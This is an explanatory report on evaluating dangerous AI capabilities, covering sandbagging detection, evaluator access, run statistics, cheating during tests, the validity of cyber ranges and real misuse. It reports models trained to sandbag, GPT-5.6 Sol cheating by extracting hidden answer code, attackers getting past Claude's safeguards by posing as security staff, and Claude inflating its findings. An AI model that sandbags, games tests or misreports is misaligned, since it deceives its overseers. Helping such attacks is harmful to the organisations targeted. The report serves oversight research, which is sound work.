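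Investigators can also check for consistency across tasks by training a model on one test and seeing whether it improves on others. This check detected the model that underperformed widely but missed the one that underperformed on a single test. The honest comparison model also improved across tasks. Improvement on other tests can therefore add to a suspicion of underperformance, but a lack of improvement does little to rule it out.

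These results come from two models, both built from the same Meta model, that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform. A model that decided by itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it might reveal its plan in its reasoning, or harder, because it might resist the training. The worked answers in the game came from a stronger model. Testers of the world's most capable model would have to get worked answers from human experts, who may not have solved the hardest tasks. Even so, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on tasks like those in the test to remove possible sandbagging, which looks like the best option available now.

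### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators often can't follow that advice, because they aren't allowed to train the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, and the developer may also provide a helpful-only version and the model's unedited reasoning. Grey-box access lets them train the model on their own examples and see some of its internal activity. White-box access lets them examine and change all of its internal workings.

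Evaluators also need information and time. If they don't know which tools the released product will have, they may build a scaffold that is too weak. If they can't see the developer's own results, they can't tell whether a difference between those results and theirs comes from the model or from their methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, build special scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong.

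According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they frequently couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks for testing. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This offers some reassurance, but it doesn't let METR check those results itself.

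Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators more access. Someone could misuse a helpful-only model, and an evaluator with deep access might leak trade secrets or learn enough to reconstruct parts of the model. Supporting outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, and testing on the developer's own servers or premises. They suggest white-box access when a deployment decision depends on the results, as it does near a capability threshold.

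Evaluators seem to need permission to train the model, and enough time to do so, more urgently than they need full white-box access. In Taylor and colleagues' game, measurements of internal activity showed promise but also raised false alarms, while training recovered the hidden ability. The developer also doesn't have to hand over the weights, because it can run the training itself on examples the evaluator sends.

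A longer testing period carries the risk that the model will change before release. Evaluators could use an early version to build their scaffolds and find out which methods work, then repeat the most important tests on the final version.

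## Counting runs and scoring results

A model that can break into a network often fails on some attempts, because its output is partly random. Testers therefore repeat the task and count the successes. On AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good.

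### What ten attempts can show

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the test indefinitely under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the lower end of the interval is the true rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of 3 or more successes in 10 attempts. The upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of 3 or fewer.

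| Result | 95% interval for the true rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | Hypothetical |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | The newer checkpoint on The Last Ones |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |

If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

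Small counts also change easily. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. The confidence intervals for the success rate are 3% to 56% and 7% to 65%, so a regulator should draw much the same conclusion from either figure.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The confidence interval for the success rate starts at 72% if AISI leaves out the unfinished run, and at 62% if it counts the run as a failure. Leaving it out is fair as long as the fault was unrelated to the model's performance.

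### Ruling out a low success rate

The chance that a model with success rate p fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 failures and no successes, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 10%. To get below 1%, they need about 300 failures. (The table's interval for 0 of 10 is a little wider than the rule suggests, because it allows for a 2.5% error at the top instead of 5%.)

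On a long test, 300 runs take a lot of time and money. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months if testers did them one after another. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, so 300 runs would cost nearly $130,000. A government institute or a large developer can afford this and can run many attempts at once, but it would probably have more trouble finding enough experts to read the logs.

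A test of 300 runs may fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would succeed at least once in 300 runs about 78% of the time. To clear such a model, testers need more runs and a rule that allows a few successes.

Evaluators can save effort by running fewer attempts where the answer is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that repeats a task until the estimate is precise or stable enough. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports that the method cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials in a representative evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each. It stops less readily with weak models, where a rare success matters most.

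Testers should choose the stopping rule in advance. If they stop at the first success, they may report 1 out of 1 for a model that would have failed the next nine attempts. Stopping there is fine for finding out whether the model can ever succeed, but it makes the success rate look too high.

### An attacker can try again

The success rate per run can be much lower than an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

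1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Even a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance in 300 attempts. A success rate that seems negligible may therefore be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts and doesn't mind failing.

Showing that an attack is unlikely to succeed takes many test runs. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The testers would need about 28 times k failed runs in a row, or roughly 285 for an attacker with ten attempts.

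The price of an attempt also matters. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had said could cost five times as much as an Opus model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time. If one model succeeds 60% of the time at $250 per attempt and another succeeds 30% of the time at $50, an attacker with $250 could run the weaker model five times and have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

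Testers can report both a model's average success rate and the number of tasks it solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% and solved nine scenarios at least once. More attempts can raise this count but never lower it, so it means little unless readers know how many attempts the model had. The average doesn't show that Astra never solved one of the scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, Astra averaged about 66% on the other nine.

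### Repeating a test on one network

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the success rate stays the same and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Real attackers may do better than the formula predicts because they learn from failures, or worse because defenders notice the first attempt and block the rest. Repetition also doesn't help if the model lacks an idea the task requires. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts across ten companies, it may have a 30% chance at each one, or it may always succeed at three and always fail at seven. In the first case, an attacker who tries one randomly chosen company ten times has a 97% chance of getting in. In the second, the chance is only 30%.

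For the same reason, repeated runs on one network are weak evidence about other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes suggest that it would usually solve Zero Energy again. But they share any mistakes in how AISI built the network, such as a router misconfiguration that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and another hundred runs would have had the same flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

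Statisticians have a formula for how much information such repeats provide. If testers do m runs on each network, the total number of runs is worth about as much as this many independent ones:

total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the results on a single network are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results on different networks, and 1 if they are always the same. If ρ is 0.5, ten runs on each of ten networks give about as much information as 18 independent runs, while two runs on each of 50 networks give about as much as 67. Building 50 realistic networks from scratch is impractical, but testers could vary the software, layout and settings of the ones they have.

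### Why a success tells testers more than a failure

One valid success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. To confirm that a success is valid, reviewers have to read the logs and check that nobody helped the model, that it hadn't memorized the answer and that it didn't exploit a mistake in the test. These checks are especially important when successes are rare. If a scoring program wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, a model that fails all 300 runs will appear to have succeeded about three times.

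Failures are good evidence that a model can't do a task only if it had a fair chance to succeed, and a low token limit can prevent that. AISI compared how long people need for a task with how many tokens a model needs, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that a task that takes a person one minute takes a model thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a one-week task takes billions. If testers stop every run at 100 million tokens, 300 failures at a week-long attack mostly show that the limit was too low.

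Testers also need to try many different tasks. If a model fails one task 30 times, testers can conclude from the rule of three only that its success rate on that task is probably below 10%. If it fails 30 varied tasks once each, they can apply the same 10% bound to its average success rate across tasks of that kind, which is much closer to what a regulator wants to know. The conclusion still depends on the tasks being similar to what an attacker would face.

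Failure on hard tasks is not always good evidence of a limit on a model's abilities. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the challenges that Irregular classed as Elite in its FrontierCyber suite, and Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is a fair summary of the results, but some of those targets may have had no weakness that anyone could find. Irregular's difficulty levels are also predictions that don't always match the results, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges but only 30% of the Medium ones.

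### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon" on software tasks, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with an 11-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 11 hours, though the model's own working time may be different.

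The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) obtained very different horizons depending on how it scored these runs:

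| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cases of cheating. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 70% if they count it as success, and 40% if they discard those runs. How testers count cheating matters most on the longest tasks, because these determine where the horizon falls and METR has few of them. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of these tasks.

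Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may not have tried to do the task honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do. In a hacking test, though, breaking into the scoring system may itself be evidence of hacking ability. It would be best to fix the loophole and rerun the task, and to publish the original results under every rule.

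METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence supports it less strongly than a successful measurement by METR would have. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

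The problem extends beyond METR's software tasks. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### When models solve nearly everything

AISI measures time horizons for hacking, using a stricter standard of 80% success and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It estimated that, within this token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

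In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. Lyptus used METR's method, so these two estimates could share some of its flaws.

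Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, but AISI couldn't tell by how much. Testers need tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview never failed on the six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 failed on only one of them, and solved it every time once AISI removed the token limit.

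Six tasks are also a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected from all hacking tasks of this length, solving all six would show only that the model can solve at least 54% of such tasks. The results therefore can't establish 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks, let alone on longer ones. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

A saturated test can't show how far the best models' abilities extend beyond it, but it still shows the minimum that a model can do. It can also help testers assess smaller models. If a new version fails tasks that its predecessor solved, a tool may be broken or the model may be sandbagging. Models that all pass may still differ in cost and speed. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run, but the newer model's median cost was about 60% lower.

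### Testing too rarely or too late

If the hardest tests are too easy or too few, an AI system can cross a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assumes that testers detect each level at some rate. The testers' estimate is the highest level they have detected, so it can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

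If the detection rate is the same value, r, at every level, the chance of still having missed the crossing when danger reaches 10 is e^(−5r). This chance falls exponentially as r rises, much as the chance of an unbroken run of failures falls with more attempts. Bova and colleagues compare a strong testing programme with one that has a quarter of its detection rate. The weaker programme, with a rate of about 0.5, misses the crossing just under 10% of the time.

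The results get much worse when testers have few tests for the most dangerous abilities. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the weaker programme misses the crossing 40% of the time and the stronger one about 10%. If the threshold is also raised into that range, both miss it more than 80% of the time, even with good tests at lower levels.

Testers may also detect the crossing late. If danger rises by one level per time step and testing is equally good at every level, the weaker programme detects the crossing an average of 1.5 steps late and the stronger one 0.5 steps late. If testing gets worse above level 6, the weaker programme's average delay falls to 1.27 steps, but this is misleading because the average leaves out crossings that are never detected.

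These numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms and that danger can be measured on a single scale, and they say detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. But AISI's cyber suite had a similar weakness, because it had few long tasks by the time the leading models could solve them.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near models' current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. If testers look only slightly ahead, their estimates fall further behind as models improve. If they test only for the threshold, they don't see models approaching it and may have no safeguards ready. Starting late also costs more, because testers have to build the same tests in less time and with less idea of how quickly the danger is growing.

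Even if testers start building a harder test early, models may solve it sooner than expected. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI estimated in February that the time horizon of leading models doubles in slightly less than five months. Testers who wait until models saturate one range before starting the next could therefore spend months without a hard enough test.

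## Judging how far the test resembles the real threat

A harder cyber range is only useful if success on it is good evidence about real attacks. More runs can't establish this, because they measure how often the model succeeds on the range, not how well it would do against a company with a security team.

### Four kinds of validity

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that psychologists needed ways to judge tests of things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

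Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability testers say it measures. For example, if a model can look up the flaw online, a test of vulnerability discovery actually measures how well the model exploits known flaws, as Gekker and colleagues note. Testers can detect such problems by checking whether different tests of the same ability rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this for 56 tests and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Rankings from safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly, and those from one common test of social bias agreed more with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests. Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked models in much the same order. If this is also true of dangerous-capability tests, a higher biology score may mostly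 mean that the model has improved in general. But the study included only tasks with a single question and answer, so its results may not apply to long hacking tests.

Content validity is how much of the threat pathway a set of tests covers. The Last Ones, for example, starts inside the network, so it leaves out the break-in. Public tests have larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the capabilities in the EU AI Act's taxonomy. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned models' tendency to make things up. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and institutes test some of these abilities privately, but outsiders who haven't seen those tests can't judge their coverage.

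External validity is how far a result holds outside the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard question set correctly, testers can expect a similar score on more questions from that set, but the problems real attackers face don't come from it. In one study that CSIS describes, for example, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no such clear gain, perhaps because writing a plan is only part of the work.

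Whether a flaw in a test threatens external validity can depend on how testers word their conclusion. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses token limits as an example. Suppose a low limit cuts a model's attempts short. If testers conclude that the model can't do the task, they have measured its ability badly. If they conclude only that it can't do the task within that limit, the measurement is fine, but they still have to ask whether real attackers would face the same limit.

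Predictive validity is how well test scores predict later events, in this case real harm. It is the hardest of the four to establish. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out criterion validity, the broader category that includes predictive validity, because researchers have no accepted gold standard to compare the tests with. Severe harms are also rare, and developers act on the scores. If a company restricts a model because of a high score and nobody misuses it, the test may have been useful, but the score will look like a poor predictor.

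Researchers often don't check validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most were general benchmarks. The Last Ones is far more realistic than a typical one, but evaluators still need to check what it leaves out.

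### Listing the differences

Testers can judge how closely a test resembles the real threat by listing every difference between the two. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, already has a place for the settings that a test represents poorly and how this limits the result. It also helps to record whether each difference makes the test easier or harder than the real attack, and whether that difference alone could reverse the conclusion.

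Testers should first write down the conclusion they intend to draw from the test, because a difference between the test and the real threat that would overturn one conclusion may be irrelevant to another. They can then follow the threat pathway step by step and note where the test departs from it. The table below covers eight common differences.

| Difference | Easier or harder than the real attack? | When it could reverse the conclusion |
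|---|---|---|
| No defenders watching | Easier | The model succeeds, and the conclusion covers companies with security staff |
| No penalty for noise | Easier | The model succeeds, but a real attacker would have to stay hidden for days |
| Safeguards off | Easier than using the public product, but the same as using stolen weights | The model succeeds, and the conclusion is about what customers can do with the product |
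| A clean, small network | Either: the model has less to search, but also fewer forgotten machines to exploit | Success or failure, if the real network is large and messy |
| A fixed budget | Harder, if the attacker can spend more | The model fails while its results are still improving at the limit |
| No human partner | Harder, if the attacker has skilled people | The model fails at a step where a short hint would have helped |
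| A stated goal | The same for misuse, since a criminal also states a goal, but easier if the worry is a model acting on its own | The model succeeds, and the conclusion is that it would attack unprompted |
| A harmless substitute material | Either, depending on how hard it is to work with | Success or failure, if specialists haven't compared it with the real material |

The first two differences apply to The Last Ones. Either could reverse the conclusion that Mythos Preview can break into companies in general, but neither undermines AISI's narrower conclusion about small, weakly defended networks. Narrowing the conclusion is often the easiest way to deal with a difference.

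A newly built test network can be harder to attack than a real one. Real companies sometimes fail to clean up fully after a break-in, so a later attacker may find part of the work already done. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier. A new test network has no leftovers from earlier attacks unless its designers add them.

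Some differences between a test and the real threat are large enough to reverse the conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. With a better scaffold and the same target programs, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Anyone who had used the first result to argue that the model was harmless would have been wrong.

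### Why the differences do not cancel

Most lists will include some differences that make the test easier and some that make it harder. Testers usually know the direction of each difference but not its size, so they can't assume that the differences roughly balance.

Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts on an undefended network with a low token limit. A real attacker would have a larger token budget but would face defenders. If the larger budget doubles the success rate to 60%, the attacker succeeds 48% of the time when defenders stop one attack in five, but only 3% of the time when they stop 19 in 20. In both cases, the token limit makes the test harder than a real attack and the lack of defenders makes it easier, but a regulator would want very different safeguards for them.

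The effect of noise is especially hard to guess because small risks accumulate over a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 160 actions and any alarm ends it. If each action has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker gets through undetected about 4% of the time (0.98 to the power of 160). If the chance is 0.1%, the attacker gets through about 85% of the time. Testers who haven't measured how often a model's actions set off alarms can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

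Differences between the test and the real threat can also affect each other. A model that has to avoid detection may need to work more slowly and check more before it acts, so a token limit that was generous in a test where detection didn't matter may be too low when it does. Some differences matter only for some attackers. A criminal can avoid well-defended companies, but a spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, so an average over the two would not accurately describe the threat from either.

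Testers can still make progress by focusing on the differences that could explain the result. When a model succeeds, they should worry about whatever made the test easier than the real attack, and when it fails, about whatever made it harder. They can then change the most important of these differences and run the test again. AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response for this reason, and because it expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. RAND also recommends environments with active defenders.

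### A real espionage campaign

Real attacks help check how realistic the tests are. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

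This attack differed from a typical cyber test in several ways listed in the table. Claude's safeguards were on, but the attackers got past them by posing as employees of security firms and giving Claude small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude also worked with people, who chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as attacking a system, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

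Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A test that scores only whether the model reached the final file would not measure how much of an attacker's time these false claims waste.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but many security specialists doubted its account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called it "made up" and others thought the company had overstated what happened. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Toby Murray noted complaints that the AI's role was unclear. A consultant quoted by The Stack objected that Anthropic had published no indicators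 of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had further evidence pointing to China but could not disclose it. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, has since listed the campaign and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it adds little independent confirmation.

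Tentler's objection looks weaker now that AISI has watched newer models complete long attacks without help. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't establish what Claude did in September 2025. Even if the 80% to 90% figure is right, it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much the attack depended on Claude. A few minutes of human expert judgment might have been essential. And a state-sponsored team with standard open-source tools, which is mostly what this group used, could have broken into some of these organisations without AI.

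Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* compares the campaign with the company's own test results. Irregular concluded that models could give useful tactical help with a good scaffold and human assistance, but still lacked the robustness and strategic coherence for fully autonomous campaigns. The campaign fits this description well, at least for the models of 2025.

### What 832 banned accounts show

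One campaign can't show how attackers generally use models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to MITRE's catalogue.

Most attackers used Claude to prepare. About 69% used it to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Cyber ranges therefore focus much more on the later stages of an attack than most attackers in this period did. That focus can still be useful, because the 54 actors who used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the entire group. A regulator worried about the most serious attacks should care more about these 54 than about the hundreds who wanted help with malware.

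The espionage group got the maximum score of 100, but it used only about 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors used at least as many. It stood out because its scaffold let Claude link the techniques and decide what to do next. Cyber ranges directly test this ability, which puzzles would miss.

The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This fits the rise in test scores over the same period, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk scores. Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and Claude graded one of its components. The sample is also selective, because the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

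Anthropic's next misuse report came out in September 2026 and covered December 2025 to August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that criminals and state-backed hackers were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of their attacks, often with people only overseeing the work. The cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to CyberScoop, the report also concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, which is a stronger claim than a set of selected cases can support. WDBO reported that it also describes attempted biological misuse. Such attempts are evidence of what people want from a model, but they don't show how much it would help them.

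All this evidence comes from one company's records of its own models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists other sources, including criminal forums and the malware and logs that investigators recover after an attack. Company records are the most detailed, but they cover only models that the company hosts, so they miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports rarely let anyone confidently attribute a trend to AI.

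### Good engineering, rejected research

Many tests of an agent's ability to do AI research give it a number to improve, such as the speed of training a small model, and score the result automatically. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these tasks. But researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when to start again.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who had written the original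 papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned them after small, weak experiments and defended less interesting conclusions. Their own automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

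Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the original scaffold had caused the problems. Most of them appeared again, although this agent ran out of credits in just over two days.

The study is small, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. They also accept that AI companies might speed up their research a lot without automating open-ended work. Stronger models have come out since the study. Even so, it gives good reason not to treat high scores on engineering tests as evidence that a model can run a research project.

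It also shows that expert guesses about such gaps can be unreliable. Before seeing the results, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. When they can, testers should therefore measure the effect of an important difference instead of relying on experts to estimate it.

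Hacking tests probably predict performance in real attacks better than engineering tests predict performance in research. A real attack provides much of the same quick feedback as a test, but researchers get no such feedback on whether a question is worth asking. The espionage campaign fits this pattern, since Claude did most of the technical work while people chose the targets.

### Whether scores mean anything outside the test

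Some sceptics argue that tests measure only how well models do on tests. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) contends that researchers must either admit the limits of their risk assessments or build evaluations that include real-world impact. Predicting harm from a score requires assumptions about the attacker, the target and the defenders, most of which nobody has tested. A developer can also train a model on tasks like those in the test, which raises the score without necessarily helping an attacker much.

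The evidence from biology and AI research supports the sceptics, because good results on written questions and engineering tasks did not clearly carry over to laboratory work or publishable research.

In cyber, however, better results on harder and more varied tests have repeatedly come before real effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that after January 2025, test results improved and evidence emerged of attackers using AI in real operations. Models completed AISI's simulated attacks for the first time in spring 2026. The surge in published vulnerabilities and the attack on Hugging Face followed that summer.

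This sequence doesn't prove that the tests predict harm. General progress in AI could raise test scores and enable real attacks at the same time, even if the tests measured the wrong skills. People also tend to remember the warnings that came true. But the sequence is hard to explain if cyber tests measure only test performance. The harder tests measure the ability to find new flaws and to link many steps without help, and models have now used both abilities against real systems.

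The sceptics' argument is still strong on quantifying risk, because nobody knows how to convert a score on puzzles or cyber ranges into the probability of a serious attack. In biology, nobody has yet shown that high scores lead to real harm. The absence of a known attack is little reassurance, because such attacks would be rare anyway and developers have kept safeguards on their strongest models.

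Developers could test more directly whether scores predict misuse by recording, before a release, what misuse they expect at a given score, then comparing this with what they find over the following year. Anthropic could do this for each stage of an attack, since it tests its models' hacking skills and records which stages attackers use them for. It would have to allow for its safeguards, which may block some stages more effectively than others. It would also have little misuse data on its most capable models if it restricted access to them, and Guru and colleagues' study covers only models that were generally available.

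## Setting a threshold and deciding whether it has been crossed

Even if developers could reliably predict misuse from a test score, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. That decision involves three kinds of threshold that people often confuse.

| Kind of threshold | What it specifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The highest acceptable chance of a given harm | At most a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage |
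| Capability threshold | An ability that would raise the risk to that level | With the model, a criminal group gets into a company in 5% of its attempts |
| Test cut-off | A score that indicates the ability | The model succeeds in 10% of attempts on a cyber range |

To get from the first row to the second, suppose 20 groups would use the model this way each year, each would attack one company, and one break-in in 100 would cause $1 billion of damage. If each group succeeds with probability p, the expected number of break-ins this damaging per year is 20 × p × 0.01, or 0.2p. To keep this at or below 1%, p must be at most 5%. If testers also believe that the model succeeds twice as often on their range as it would against real companies, the cut-off on the range is 10%.

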